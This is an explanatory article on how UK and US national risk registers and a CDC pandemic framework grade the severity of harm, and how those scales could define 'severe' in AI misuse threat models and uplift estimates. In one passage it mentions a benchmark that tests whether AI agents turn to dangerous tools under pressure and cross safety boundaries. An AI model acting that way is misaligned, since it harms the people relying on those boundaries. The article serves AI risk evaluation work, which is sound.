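# National risk registers' impact scales as templates for grading the severity of AI harm

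## What is an impact scale, and why would an AI threat model need one?

An impact scale is a set of ordered levels for grading how much harm an event does, regardless of how likely it is. Governments use such scales to plan for floods, epidemics, power cuts and terrorist attacks. Each level covers a range of values, called a band, such as 41 to 200 deaths. An event usually gets a separate grade for each kind of harm, such as deaths, lost money and interrupted services.

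AI companies and their regulators want to know whether an AI system could help somebody carry out a serious attack, so they have to define "serious". The scales that governments already use for other emergencies are an obvious place to look.

Severity and likelihood need to be kept separate from the start. Severity is the amount of harm an event does if it happens. British officials call it impact, and the US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) calls it consequence. The *Risk Lexicon* notes that analysts commonly measure it in human, economic and psychological terms and by the damage to an organisation's ability to do its work. Likelihood is the chance that the event happens, usually within a stated period. Risk combines the two. A word like "dangerous" blurs the difference between a large asteroid strike, which is very severe but very unlikely, and a burst water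 main, which is likely but much less severe.

### What governments use the scales for

A national risk assessment compares emergencies that have little in common, so that a government can decide what to prepare for. *National Risk Assessments*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), traces the practice to the early 2000s, when European governments began to coordinate fields they had run separately, such as policing, disaster management and industrial safety. The OECD's *National Risk Assessments* (2018) covers twenty countries that now do these assessments. A flood may drown few people but ruin thousands of houses, while a pandemic harms people without damaging houses. Governments compare such different emergencies because money for generators, hospital beds and trained staff is limited, and ministers need a reason to spend it on one danger rather than another.

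The comparison only works if every department grades the same kind of scenario. Under British guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), each department describes a reasonable worst-case scenario for its risk, meaning the worst plausible version after highly unlikely variations are excluded. Otherwise one department might submit its best case and another its worst, and the ranking would reflect how optimistic each department was.

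Three schemes are public and detailed enough to serve as templates for AI. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July 2026, is the public version of an internal National Security Risk Assessment. It covers 95 risks and scores the impact of sudden emergencies from 1 to 5, according to the companion *Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011) is an unclassified summary that the US Department of Homeland Security issued in December 2011; the full results remain secret. PPD 8 is the presidential directive on national preparedness that prompted the assessment. The third scheme is for pandemics. *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics*, by Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2013) at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC),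 grades influenza separately on how easily it spreads and how ill it makes people. The CDC's *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (2017) replace a 2007 index with the same approach, which they call the Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework.

These schemes already grade several events that people fear AI might help cause. The British register has entries for a pandemic, a national power failure and, new in 2026, a cyber attack on water infrastructure.

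### Levels, bands and multiples

Most impact scales are ordinal, which means that level 4 is worse than level 3, but the level numbers alone don't show how much worse. The size of a step can also differ between scales, as it does in the pandemic framework. On its seven-level scale for the share of sick people who die, each full band starts at two to two and a half times the value where the previous one started. On its five-level scale for the share of a community that falls ill, the bands rise by roughly five percentage points at a time.

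On a logarithmic scale, each band covers values a fixed number of times larger than those in the band below. Here is an invented example that multiplies by ten.

| Level | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 |
| 2 | 11 to 100 |
| 3 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,001 to 10,000 |
| 5 | 10,001 to 100,000 |

A train crash that kills 50 people is graded level 2, and an epidemic that kills 50,000, a thousand times as many, is graded level 5. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which explains the 2023 edition of the British register, says the scales are non-linear so that very large differences fit on one chart.

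Grouping harms into bands loses the detail within each band. On the invented scale, accidents with 110 and 900 deaths get the same grade, while accidents with 100 and 101 deaths get different ones. Arithmetic on the grades also gives misleading results. If one event causes 5 deaths (level 1) and another causes 50,000 (level 5), their average grade is 3, which stands for at most a thousand deaths, but their average toll is about 25,000, which falls in level 5. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists both faults among 24 in risk matrices of this kind, and argues for replacing the matrices with actual quantities and their uncertainties. That is a reasonable ideal where the quantities exist, but for events that have never happened they often do not, and a broad band may be the most that anyone can defend.

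### Threat models and uplift

A threat model describes who could cause harm with an AI system, how they could do it, and how much harm would follow. The term comes from computer security. In practice, the last part is often missing. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents turn to dangerous tools under pressure, has a threat model with the usual parts: an actor (here the AI agent itself), the actor's goals and capabilities, and the assets to protect. It doesn't estimate the amount of harm, but an estimate would add little to this test because the assets are safety boundaries, which an agent either crosses or doesn't.

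With misuse, by contrast, a developer has to decide whether the harm that could result is bad enough to justify costly safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which requires a plausible threat model "that would create severe harm" for each capability the company formally tracks. Whether a capability meets this requirement depends largely on what counts as "severe", and the amounts that developers and legislators attach to such words, if they attach any, vary widely.

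A threat model also needs to account for uplift, which is how much an AI system increases the chance or size of harm compared with the same actor working without it. Researchers estimate uplift in trials that give one group access to a model and withhold it from a control group. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that they then treat the difference in performance as evidence of what the model adds to real-world risk.

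Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put uplift into a formula. For each type of attack, the harm to expect in a year is

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

An analyst calculates the expected loss with AI and without it, subtracts, and adds up the differences over all types of attack. Suppose, to use invented figures, that criminals make 100 attempts a year, that 2% succeed and that each success costs $5 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 300 and the success rate to 4%, the loss becomes $60 million, so the uplift is $50 million a year, even though each successful attack does no more damage than before. Anterola and colleagues build their main cyber calculation in much this way, with AI adding attempts and making some of them more likely to succeed while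 the harm of each successful attack stays fixed. Anyone who estimates uplift therefore has to say whether the figure measures harm per event or harm per year.

### One sentence, two tests

Writing about AI risk often includes claims such as "The model could help cause a catastrophic cyber attack." An evaluator cannot test such a claim until someone specifies how many people would be affected, how much money would be lost, and which services would be disrupted and for how long. Official wording can be longer without being much more precise. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, applies when a model provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", where "sufficient", "high impact" and "severe" each need a number.

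Suppose that "catastrophic" means at least a billion dollars in losses from corrupted or inaccessible data, the minimum DHS used in 2011 for putting a cyber attack on data on its national list. An attacker could reach that total by causing $200,000 in losses at each of 5,000 poorly defended firms. The number of successful attacks would therefore matter most, and a model's failure against a well-guarded electricity company would matter little. The evaluator should measure how many ordinary networks the model can help break into on a given budget, how convincing its fraudulent messages are, and how much of an extortion scheme it can run without a person directing every step.

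If "catastrophic" means a whole country without electricity for several days, one successful attack is enough, but it is very hard to carry out. The attackers have to reach the systems that control physical equipment, understand how the grid behaves, stay hidden while they prepare, and then hold off engineers who are trying to restore supply. Keeping the grid down for days requires much more of them than causing an outage that operators can fix within the hour. To test whether a model could help, the evaluator needs long chains of dependent steps against hardened targets, and probably advice from people who run power networks. A model that could help defraud half the country's small businesses might fail every part of that test.

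The choice of reading also determines whose uplift to measure. Ordinary criminals are natural subjects for a test of mass fraud but a poor choice for a test of an attack on the grid. Novices would probably fail at such an attack with or without the model, so the trial would show no uplift even if the model were a real help to an experienced team. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recommends that evaluators be more specific about whom their tests are meant to represent, which is hard to do until they know how large a harm they are testing for.

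Official schemes show that the phrase "cyber attack" covers events of different severity. DHS counted a cyber attack with physical effects as a national-level event if it caused at least one death or $100 million in losses, a lower threshold than it set for attacks on data. A national-level event in this sense can be far less severe than a catastrophe. In Britain, an earlier edition of the register rated cyber attacks on infrastructure "moderate" as a group but rated an attack that brings down the entire electricity transmission system "catastrophic", according to the cybersecurity news site The Record.

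### Planning, ranking and triggering

People use impact scales to plan a response, rank risks against one another, and decide when a rule applies. Even a scale with clear bands suits some of these uses better than others.

The pandemic framework is a planning tool. If a new influenza makes people gravely ill, Reed and colleagues suggest early treatment for everyone who catches it, along with measures to slow its spread. If it is no worse than seasonal flu but far more widespread, it may be better for health officials to reduce transmission and prepare schools and workplaces for absences. The levels are useful as long as they separate situations that call for different actions, and the exact toll matters less. Planners can often ignore the cause as well. The UK government says that it prepares for the consequences that many risks share, whatever their cause. A hospital, for example, needs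 the same generator whether a storm or a hacker cut the power. In an AI threat model, however, the cause is essential, because a developer can act only on the routes to harm that run through its own system.

When a scale is used for ranking, wide bands do little damage as long as the order comes out right. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes a chart of likelihood against severity as a screening tool for deciding which problems to treat first, and DHS claimed only that its own comparisons were accurate to within a factor of about ten. But *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns that when the least likely events are also the most harmful, as is common in terrorism, a chart with low, medium and high grades can reverse the true ranking and perform worse than random choice. The gravest kinds of AI misuse are probably also the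 least likely, which is a reason to distrust any ranking of them based on grades alone.

An impact scale has to be most exact when it is used as a trigger, so that some consequence follows once a value crosses a line. For example, an event enters the American list at $100 million, and a developer's policy may require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. The line must be definite, and outsiders must be able to check whether a model has crossed it. Anterola and colleagues find that AI companies often rely on their own private tests, which makes such a check difficult. Broad logarithmic bands cause another problem for triggers, though not for planners. Suppose a rule required safeguards whenever AI moved an attack up a level on the tenfold scale above. The rule would not apply to a model that raised the death toll from 110 to 900, but it would apply to one that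 raised it from 100 to 101.

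## How does the UK National Risk Register score a scenario from 1 to 5?

The 2026 register's new risks include a cyber attack on water infrastructure. In the scenario, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, a hostile actor gets into the systems that control a water company's physical equipment and releases destructive malware. The company can no longer monitor or control its plant. A large population faces major disruption to its water and sewage services, some people die or fall ill, and recovery takes several months. The government rates the impact "moderate" (level 3 of 5) and the likelihood at 5–25%. Officials use much the same process to grade every entry, from floods to terrorism, and the public sees only part of that process.

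### The register and the classified assessment behind it

The government scores scenarios in the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document for central government and local emergency planning bodies. The public register is mainly for businesses, charities and other organisations that need contingency plans. Hundreds of experts, including some from the intelligence agencies, contribute to the classified assessment. The full round completed in autumn 2022 used 25,000 pieces of data, according to the Cabinet Office.

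Officials now reassess individual risks as evidence or circumstances change, and the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) was the first public edition to follow this practice. It raised the impact score of African swine fever, a disease of pigs, from 2 to 3 and lowered the likelihood score of physical attacks on infrastructure from 4 to 3. The 2025 edition had 89 entries. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, the government added seven for 2026 and removed one, the disruption of Russian gas supplies. The register now has 95 entries, made up of 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios.

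Officials choose risks for the register to represent the range of emergencies the country might face, not to list every one. A scenario's absence therefore doesn't mean that anyone has judged it harmless or impossible.

### The owner and its scenario

Each risk has an owner, a department or other government organisation responsible for assessing its impact and likelihood. The owner assesses a reasonable worst-case scenario, which has to be bad enough to stretch the people planning for it, but not so extreme that they spend money on something that will almost certainly never happen. Owners consult experts to decide how extreme the scenario should be. The Cabinet Office's published method gives no probability below which a variation of the scenario is too unlikely to count.

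The pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill, although the UK government accepts that the share could be higher or lower, depending on the pathogen. The river flooding scenario assumes a two-week event in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. Neither scenario is a forecast, and the government considers milder versions of each event more likely. It also expects planners to consider other variations.

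Each score applies to a particular scenario, not to a type of hazard. For example, the 2025 register has three entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. It rates the impact of the smaller-scale attack as "limited" (level 2), the medium-scale attack as "moderate" (3) and the larger-scale attack as "catastrophic" (5).

Owners write additional scenarios for the same risk when the harm would be substantially different or would require different plans. The register labels these with letters, so tidal, river and surface water flooding are 53a, 53b and 53c in 2026. The government has made more use of multiple scenarios since Covid-19. Before 2023, it based its pandemic scenario on an influenza-like illness because it assumed that a plan for influenza would work for most diseases that spread through the air. Owners must now also show how long-running problems, such as AI,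 could make a sudden emergency worse.

### Seven scores for harm

The owner assesses the scenario's harm along seven impact dimensions:

- **Human welfare:** deaths directly attributable to the event, casualties (which include illness, injury and harm to mental health), and people who need evacuation or shelter.
- **Essential services:** interruptions to energy, water, food, transport, telecommunications, healthcare, the emergency services, schooling, banking and other finance, or the work of government.
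- **Economic damage:** financial cost, including lost working hours.
- **Behaviour:** changes in how people act, and public outrage.
- **Security:** effects on law enforcement, the armed forces, border security and the criminal justice system.
- **Environment:** damage to the natural environment.
- **International effects:** damage to Britain's foreign relations and influence, to international development and to international law, as well as displacement and migration between countries.

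The register scores each dimension from 0 to 5, based on the scope, scale and duration of the harm that the scenario could foreseeably cause. For a loss of water supply, the score depends on how many people lose water and for how long. The UK government warns that an outage affecting hundreds of thousands of customers, or lasting for weeks or months, could overwhelm the standard response. The water attack would presumably score above 0 for at least human welfare, essential services and economic damage, and perhaps for public outrage.

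Officials then combine the seven scores into one overall impact score, determined mainly by the most severe consequences. Owners also collect evidence on whether the scenario would hurt vulnerable people disproportionately, but they don't score it as a separate dimension.

The government publishes example indicators for deaths, casualties and economic cost. These are the bands in the 2025 edition, exactly as printed.

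| Indicator | 1 (minor) | 2 (limited) | 3 (moderate) | 4 (significant) | 5 (catastrophic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1–8 | 9–40 | 41–200 | 201–1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Casualties | 1–18 | 17–80 | 81–400 | 400–2,000 | over 2,000 |
| Economic cost | millions of pounds | tens of millions | hundreds of millions | billions | tens of billions |

The upper limit for deaths rises fivefold from each level to the next, while the cost bands rise tenfold. Moving up three levels therefore takes about 125 times as many deaths or 1,000 times the financial loss.

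The casualty bands overlap, so an event with 17 or 18 casualties fits both level 1 and level 2, and one with 400 fits both level 3 and level 4. These overlaps are probably errors. The other casualty limits are twice the corresponding limits for deaths, which suggests that the first band should end at 16 and the fourth should start at 401. The overlaps hardly matter for planning hospital capacity, but anyone who copied the table into a rule with legal or commercial consequences would need to correct them.

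The 2026 edition seems to keep the same bands, although the evidence covers only level 3. Infosecurity Magazine explains the new edition's "moderate" rating as up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost reaching hundreds of millions of pounds, which are the 2025 limits for that level. These figures describe the level in general, not the expected effects of the water attack, whose death toll could be well below 200 if the loss of services accounts for most of its score.

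When scoring impact, owners concentrate on effects within the United Kingdom, even if the event happens abroad. In the 2026 register, a nuclear miscalculation that doesn't involve the UK or its allies has an impact score of 4, one level below a pandemic. Such an event could kill enormous numbers of people in other countries, so the domestic focus is probably why it doesn't score 5.

### How likely is the scenario?

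The likelihood score measures the chance that the reasonable worst-case scenario happens at least once within a fixed period, not the chance of any flood or cyber attack, which would be close to certain. For accidents and natural hazards, the period is five years, and owners estimate the probability from data, models and expert analysis.

Malicious acts need a different method because past frequency is a poor guide to what attackers will do next. Assessors judge the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of likely targets, then combine these judgements into a single percentage likelihood. They assess malicious acts over only two years because these threats can change much more quickly than the risk of severe weather or machinery failure.

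The percentage then falls into one of five bands. The government aligns these bands with the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) yardstick, a standard vocabulary that British intelligence analysts use to express probability.

| Likelihood score | Chance within the period | Intelligence analysts' wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | remote chance |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | remote chance |
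| 3 | 1–5% | remote chance |
| 4 | 5–25% | highly unlikely |
| 5 | over 25% | anything from "unlikely" to "almost certain" |

Like the death bands, the likelihood bands widen by a factor of five, so a scenario at level 3 is about five times as likely as one at level 2. The top band starts at only 25% because all the scenarios in the assessment are fairly improbable. An event with a 30% chance therefore gets the same likelihood score as one that is almost certain.

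The numerical probabilities are safer to use than the verbal labels. An analyst who reports a "remote chance" of an attack could mean any of the bottom three levels, from almost zero to 5%. Level 4, a probability of 5–25%, is "highly unlikely" in the intelligence vocabulary, but the UK government's guide to the 2026 register calls it "High" when describing the pandemic. Both labels make sense in context, since a 10% chance is small for an everyday event but large for a national catastrophe.

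The two periods also complicate comparisons between malicious and non-malicious risks, whose scores the Cabinet Office treats as comparable and plots on one chart. An attack with a 3% chance of happening in two years gets a likelihood score of 3. If the threat stayed the same for five years, the chance would grow to about 7%, which earns a 4. A flood with the same yearly probability, assessed over five years, would therefore appear one level more likely than the attack. The shorter period suits threats that change quickly, but readers should check which period applies before comparing the two kinds of risk.

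### Confidence ratings and expert challenge

Each owner scores its own risk, so reviewers from industry, charities, universities and elsewhere in government check the scores. They look for missing information, areas of uncertainty and long-term trends that give context to the scenario. They also help resolve inconsistencies in how different owners have scored impact.

For the assessment behind the 2023 register, officials organised much of this review into groups. Some examined the scenarios within a theme, such as cyber risks. Others compared one kind of impact, such as damage to essential services, across different risks. A further group considered the effects on vulnerable people. The groups that worked across risks are especially important on a scale like this one. A cyber specialist can judge whether the water scenario is realistic, but only someone who has also seen the entries for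 floods and power cuts can tell whether a 3 for essential services means a similar amount of disruption in each.

Officials also attach a confidence rating to the impact and likelihood scores. The rating reflects the quality and reliability of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis, and outside events that could change the result. Each risk's own page shows the score as a dot, with lines extending from it to show the uncertainty. The chart that combines all the risks shows only their identifying numbers, so a speculative hazard looks as certain as a well-documented one.

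### Four risks on the 2026 matrix

The combined chart, called the risk matrix, is a grid with five levels of impact on one axis and five levels of likelihood on the other. These four entries come from the 2026 version.

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5 (catastrophic) | 4 (5–25%) | five years |
| Terrorist attacks in publicly accessible locations | 4 (significant) | 5 (over 25%) | two years |
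| River flooding | 4 (significant) | 3 (1–5%) | five years |
| Cyber attacks | 3 (moderate) | 4 (5–25%) | two years |

Officials give the terrorist attacks and the river flood the same overall impact score, although an attack in a crowded place kills and injures people directly, while the flood scenario also cuts off electricity and telecommunications for weeks. They rate the attacks as far more likely, even though they assess that likelihood over a shorter period. The terrorism entry's impact score has risen from level 3 in 2025. The government attributes changes to several of its terrorism and state-threat assessments to better evidence, so the rise does not necessarily mean that terrorists have become more dangerous.

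No risk on the grid is placed worse than the pandemic, because no catastrophic risk has a likelihood of 5. A failure of water infrastructure shares its position. The government raised the impact of that failure to 5 in this edition after further analysis of the effects on essential services. A national power failure is also catastrophic, but the government describes it as a low-likelihood event.

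Two disasters at the same level can differ in size, particularly at level 5, the highest, where the bands have no upper limit. The Record associates Covid-19 with more than 200,000 deaths in the United Kingdom, which is 200 times the number at which level 5 begins. This is a small problem for a government deciding whether to prepare for pandemics, since it should prepare whether one would kill 1,000 people or 200,000, but it would be a bigger problem for someone trying to distinguish a disaster that kills 2,000 people from one that kills 2 million.

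### What the public cannot see

The fourth entry in the table, cyber attacks, is a group of risks rather than a single scenario. The government groups some of its most sensitive risks when they expose the country to similar harm and call for similar preparations. A group's position on the matrix is the average of its members' impact and likelihood scores. The UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015) already showed categories such as "terrorist attacks on crowded places" instead of the exact positions of the attacks within them.

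Averaging the scores within a group avoids publishing a precise ranking of attacks on the gas, electricity and fuel networks, which would be useful to an attacker. But it also hides the worst cases. If a group contains three attacks with impact scores of 5, 2 and 2, the average is 3, and a reader of the matrix would see a moderate risk with no sign that one of the three is catastrophic.

The water attack's published grades, an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 5–25%, are the same as those of the cyber group as a whole. They may be the scenario's own scores or the group's average. If they are the average, the classified scores for an attack on a water company could be higher or lower than the published ones.

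The government also leaves some highly sensitive areas out of the register, and it gives only the overall impact score for a risk, without the seven scores that went into it. A reader can't tell whether a 4 reflects hundreds of deaths, billions of pounds in losses or a long interruption to the water supply.

The government also hasn't published most of the indicators. The public bands cover only deaths, casualties and economic cost, which belong to two of the seven dimensions. Within those two, there are no public bands for evacuated people or lost working hours. For essential services, the government names ten kinds of service but doesn't say how many households must lose power, or for how many days, before the score rises from 3 to 4. It also doesn't publish a measure of public outrage or of damage to the criminal justice system. An AI developer could copy the British bands for deaths and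 economic cost, but would have to write its own for disruption to essential services.

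## How did the US Strategic National Risk Assessment define a national-level event?

The 2011 US Strategic National Risk Assessment defines a national-level event as a threat or hazard that fits a written description and, for about half the entries, causes at least a stated amount of harm. DHS decided which events were serious enough to include, then estimated how often each would happen and the deaths, financial losses and other harms it would cause, rather than grading them from 1 to 5. It published every entry threshold, whereas the British government doesn't publish most of its indicators.

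### A list for deciding what to prepare for

Presidential Policy Directive 8, dated 30 March 2011, called for a National Preparedness Goal based on the capabilities the country would need against its greatest risks. To identify the events that would demand the most, the Secretary of Homeland Security led the assessment with support from the offices of the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General. The analysts reported their findings that September, and the short timetable accounts for some of the gaps in their work. Most of the public detail about their method comes from *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* (2015), an unclassified version of the technical report that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) completed four years later.

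The list has 23 events in three groups. Nine are natural, including floods, hurricanes and pandemic influenza. Four are technological or accidental, such as a dam failure or a chemical spill. The other ten are deliberate, from armed assaults and cyber attacks to terrorists detonating a nuclear weapon.

All 23 events are acute risks, because DHS included only events with a distinct beginning and end. It left out drug trafficking, cancer and car accidents, although these can pose a greater risk to an ordinary person than many events on the list. It also left out electric grid failure, which participants suggested for a future edition.

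### The entry thresholds

The US Strategic National Risk Assessment set a minimum amount of harm for eleven of its 23 events. The other twelve only had to fit their descriptions to count as national-level.

| Event | Minimum harm |
|---|---|
| Earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire | over $100 million in direct economic losses |
| Accidental contamination of food | 100 people in hospital and a response by several states |
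| Dam failure | one death |
| Armed assault or terrorist bombing | one death or injury |
| Cyber attack on data | $1 billion in economic losses |
| Cyber attack with physical effects | one death or $100 million in economic losses |
| Deliberate contamination of food | none |
| Biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear terrorism | none |

DHS set the minimums for a national-level event from expert opinion and the available data, using dollar amounts for some events and casualties for others. It never treated the two as equivalent, so "one death or $100 million" does not mean that a life is worth $100 million.

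An entry threshold gives much less information about severity than a set of bands, since a $101 million flood and a $50 billion flood both qualify. The estimates that follow have to show the difference.

The threshold also affects those estimates. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten floods a year cost $50 million each and one costs $2 billion. With a minimum of $100 million, only the largest flood qualifies, and the average loss is $2 billion. If the minimum drops to $10 million, all eleven floods qualify, and the average loss falls to about $227 million. That is about a ninth of the earlier average, although the floods are the same and the yearly total has risen by only a quarter. Anyone who borrows an average loss from the American assessment therefore needs to use the same threshold.

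Analysts also had to decide what counted as one event. A large flood can produce dozens or hundreds of local damage reports as the water moves downstream. According to *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011*, the analysts combined reports within 100 miles and one calendar day of each other. Without a rule like this, a billion-dollar flood could appear in the records as many small floods, none of them large enough for the list.

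Cyber attacks raise the same problem. *Cyber Event affecting Data (Data as Target)* (2015), a risk sheet in a working draft of the updated assessment, excludes the small attacks that happen every day but has no rule for when to count related attacks as a single event. If a criminal group spread a billion dollars of losses over 5,000 firms, its attacks could therefore count as one national-level event or as 5,000 separate attacks, each far too small to include.

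### Why some events had no minimum

DHS explained that an event's psychological impact could make it nationally important even if it caused few casualties and little economic loss. For example, a terrorist who released a nerve agent in a railway station might kill nobody but still frighten people across the country. A minimum based on deaths or dollars would exclude that attack.

This reasoning led to different thresholds in the two entries for contaminated food. A salmonella outbreak that a supplier causes by accident qualifies only if it puts at least 100 people in hospital and requires a response in several states, whereas one that a terrorist causes on purpose qualifies without any minimum number of victims.

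DHS didn't apply the principle to every kind of terrorism, since bombings and armed assaults need at least one casualty to qualify. Some natural hazards also have no minimum, but that seems to be because their descriptions already imply a large event. The tsunami entry, for example, specifies a wave of about 50 feet striking the Pacific coast.

Omitting the minimum makes sense for a list of events that planners should consider, but it would work badly in a definition of severe harm, because a biological attack that injures nobody meets the description just as one that kills thousands does.

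### Six kinds of harm

For each event, the analysts tried to estimate harm in six categories. The definitions come from *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011*.

| Category | What analysts counted | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | people killed, from historical records or models | no historical record for some attacks |
| Injuries and illnesses | people hurt or made ill | a week of flu counts the same as a permanent disability |
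| Direct economic loss | destruction, clean-up, medical costs, interrupted business and the lost spending of people who die | omits losses to suppliers and other knock-on costs, which are often larger |
| Social displacement | people forced from home for two days or longer | a short evacuation counts the same as losing a home for good |
| Psychological distress | an index based on deaths, injuries and displacement | experts had not validated the formula |
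| Environmental impact | one of four grades chosen by experts | reflects the opinion of one informal group |

Unlike the British register, the American assessment has no separate category for essential services. A three-day power cut to a million homes counts only if it kills or injures people, costs money, forces people from their homes or damages the environment.

Even the dollar figures are not fully comparable. The flood and wildfire estimates consist mainly of damage to property and crops, because the analysts had no figures for business interruption. The pandemic estimate includes the work people would have done if they had lived, and early deaths account for about 83% of the estimate. For chemical spills, the analysts added only $42,000 per death, for lost spending. Applying the pandemic method to chemical spills would probably give a higher cost for the same number of deaths.

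The environmental grades are de minimis (minimal), low, moderate and high. Experts from the Environmental Protection Agency assigned each event a grade based on the area it would affect and the likelihood and severity of harm. They excluded damage within cities and all effects on human health, which other categories were meant to cover. They gave a cyber attack with physical effects the lowest grade, but warned that a power cut lasting more than a few days could exhaust the backup systems at sewage works and chemical plants. The grade therefore depends on how long the outage lasts, which the event's description doesn't specify.

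### How to count distressed people

The distress measure was DHS's first attempt to include psychological harm in a strategic national assessment. Researchers advised the department that the scope and severity of a disaster usually matter more to mental health than its type. They proposed a formula that uses the estimates for other harms:

distressed people = familiarity factor × (5 × deaths + injuries and illnesses + ½ × people displaced).

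The formula assumes five seriously distressed people for each death, one for each injury or illness, and one for every two people displaced. The familiarity factor ranges from 1.0 for familiar events, such as floods, to 1.3 for events that people dread or find strange. A result above 1,000,000 means "high" distress, 50,000 to 1,000,000 means "moderate", and anything lower means "low".

Take a chemical attack on a crowded stadium. *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* has a best estimate of 100,000 people displaced by a chemical attack. Suppose that the attack also kills 100 people and injures 1,000, and that experts give it the maximum familiarity factor. The result is

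1.3 × (5 × 100 + 1,000 + ½ × 100,000) = 1.3 × 51,500 = 66,950,

which is moderate distress. Displacement supplies 50,000 of the 51,500 inside the brackets. If the same attack displaced nobody, the result would be 1,950, and the grade would fall to low.

DHS dropped the minimum for chemical and biological terrorism because an attack with few casualties might still cause national alarm. That reasoning contradicts the assessment's formula, which calculates distress from casualties and displacement, so an attack with few of either always scores low. An attack that killed five people, injured 20 and displaced nobody would score about 59, even if millions of people were afraid to leave home.

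The opposite problem arises with a pandemic. In the assessment's scenario, a quarter of about 307 million people fall ill. The formula therefore counts roughly 77 million people as distressed before it adds any for deaths, although most patients would recover fully. The experts who advised DHS urged caution in using the measure and called for further research. They also estimated that four out of five distressed people would eventually recover, which leaves about one person with prolonged distress for each death.

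### Low, best and high estimates

Where the data allowed, *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* gave a low, a best and a high estimate for each harm. Displacement is the only category in which the government has published these estimates for deliberate attacks as well as natural disasters and accidents.

| Event | Low | Best | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 150 | 29,000 | 200,000 |
| Hurricane | 430 | 520,000 | 5,000,000 |
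| Dam failure | 1 | 500 | 250,000 |
| Chemical terrorism | 0 | 100,000 | 700,000 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 330,000 | 2,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Biological terrorism | 0 | 1,800 | not available |
| Cyber attack with physical effects | 0 | 400 | not available |

These ranges preserve information that a single grade would lose. In the hurricane figures, for example, a qualifying storm might displace a few hundred people or several million.

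The best estimates vary greatly in quality, however. The flood figure is an average of past floods that caused more than $100 million in damage. The dam figure, 500, is the geometric mean of the low and high values, 1 and 250,000. An ordinary average would be about 125,000, or 250 times as large. The biological figure comes from an evacuation during a tuberculosis outbreak in East Timor in 1999, and the experts DHS consulted called it arbitrary. The cyber figure comes from an accidental power cut at an American military base in Japan.

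The low and high values also mean different things for different harms. For harms with a historical record, they come from past events, so a flood worse than any in the record falls outside the range. For some terrorist attacks, they are the 5th and 95th percentiles of a model's results. The frequency and harm values aren't paired either. The most frequent floods are rarely the most destructive, so multiplying the highest frequency by the highest harm would exaggerate the risk.

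The Strategic National Risk Assessment multiplied its best estimates of frequency and harm to get an expected loss per year. In its pandemic scenario, an outbreak happens once every 10 to 60 years and kills hundreds of thousands of Americans. If an outbreak killed 200,000 people every 30 years, the expected loss would be about 6,700 deaths a year. That is well below the roughly 40,000 a year that the assessment attributes to seasonal flu, which isn't on its list of national-level events. The pandemic is on the list because its deaths would come all at once, which an annual average doesn't show.

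In 2010 the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed DHS's risk analysis. *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* reports that the council wanted DHS to consider a full range of harms, including social and psychological ones. But the council advised against merging them into one measure in an assessment that covered both terrorism and natural disasters, because the science wasn't ready.

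DHS followed this advice and compared events within each category, but did not calculate an overall impact score. Among the natural and accidental events the analysts could measure, pandemic influenza accounts for more expected deaths than all the others combined but displaces nobody. Hurricanes cause the largest expected economic losses and the most displacement. Which is worse depends on how much a reader cares about each kind of harm, and DHS left that judgement to the people using the results.

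### When the experts had no number

The analysts had no defensible estimate of the harm from cyber attacks, so they entered "Not determined" for deaths, injuries and economic losses in both *Cyber Event affecting Data (Data as Target)* and the companion sheet on attacks with physical effects. Specialists from the intelligence agencies had estimated how often such attacks would happen, but they couldn't agree on how much harm the attacks would do. DHS therefore had a secret estimate of how many attacks on data each year would cause losses of a billion dollars or more, but no estimate of how large those losses would be.

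The sheet on data attacks cites a study of 141 data breaches from 2009 that helps to explain the difficulty. The median breach exposed 1,082 records, but the average was about 1.4 million because a few enormous breaches accounted for most of the total. When losses are this uneven, a typical attack is a poor guide to a national-level one, and a single best estimate could mislead even if the experts had agreed on it.

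For attacks on data, the analysts put displacement at zero because they expected no physical damage. They marked deaths "not determined" because an attack could endanger people's health without displacing them, for instance if a hospital lost its patient records. Leaving estimates blank was more honest than inventing numbers, but it meant that DHS could not calculate psychological distress for either kind of cyber attack, and it left both out of its quantitative comparisons. A reader who looked only at the risk charts might conclude that cyber attacks were a minor concern, although DHS warned in its public summary that they could be catastrophic.

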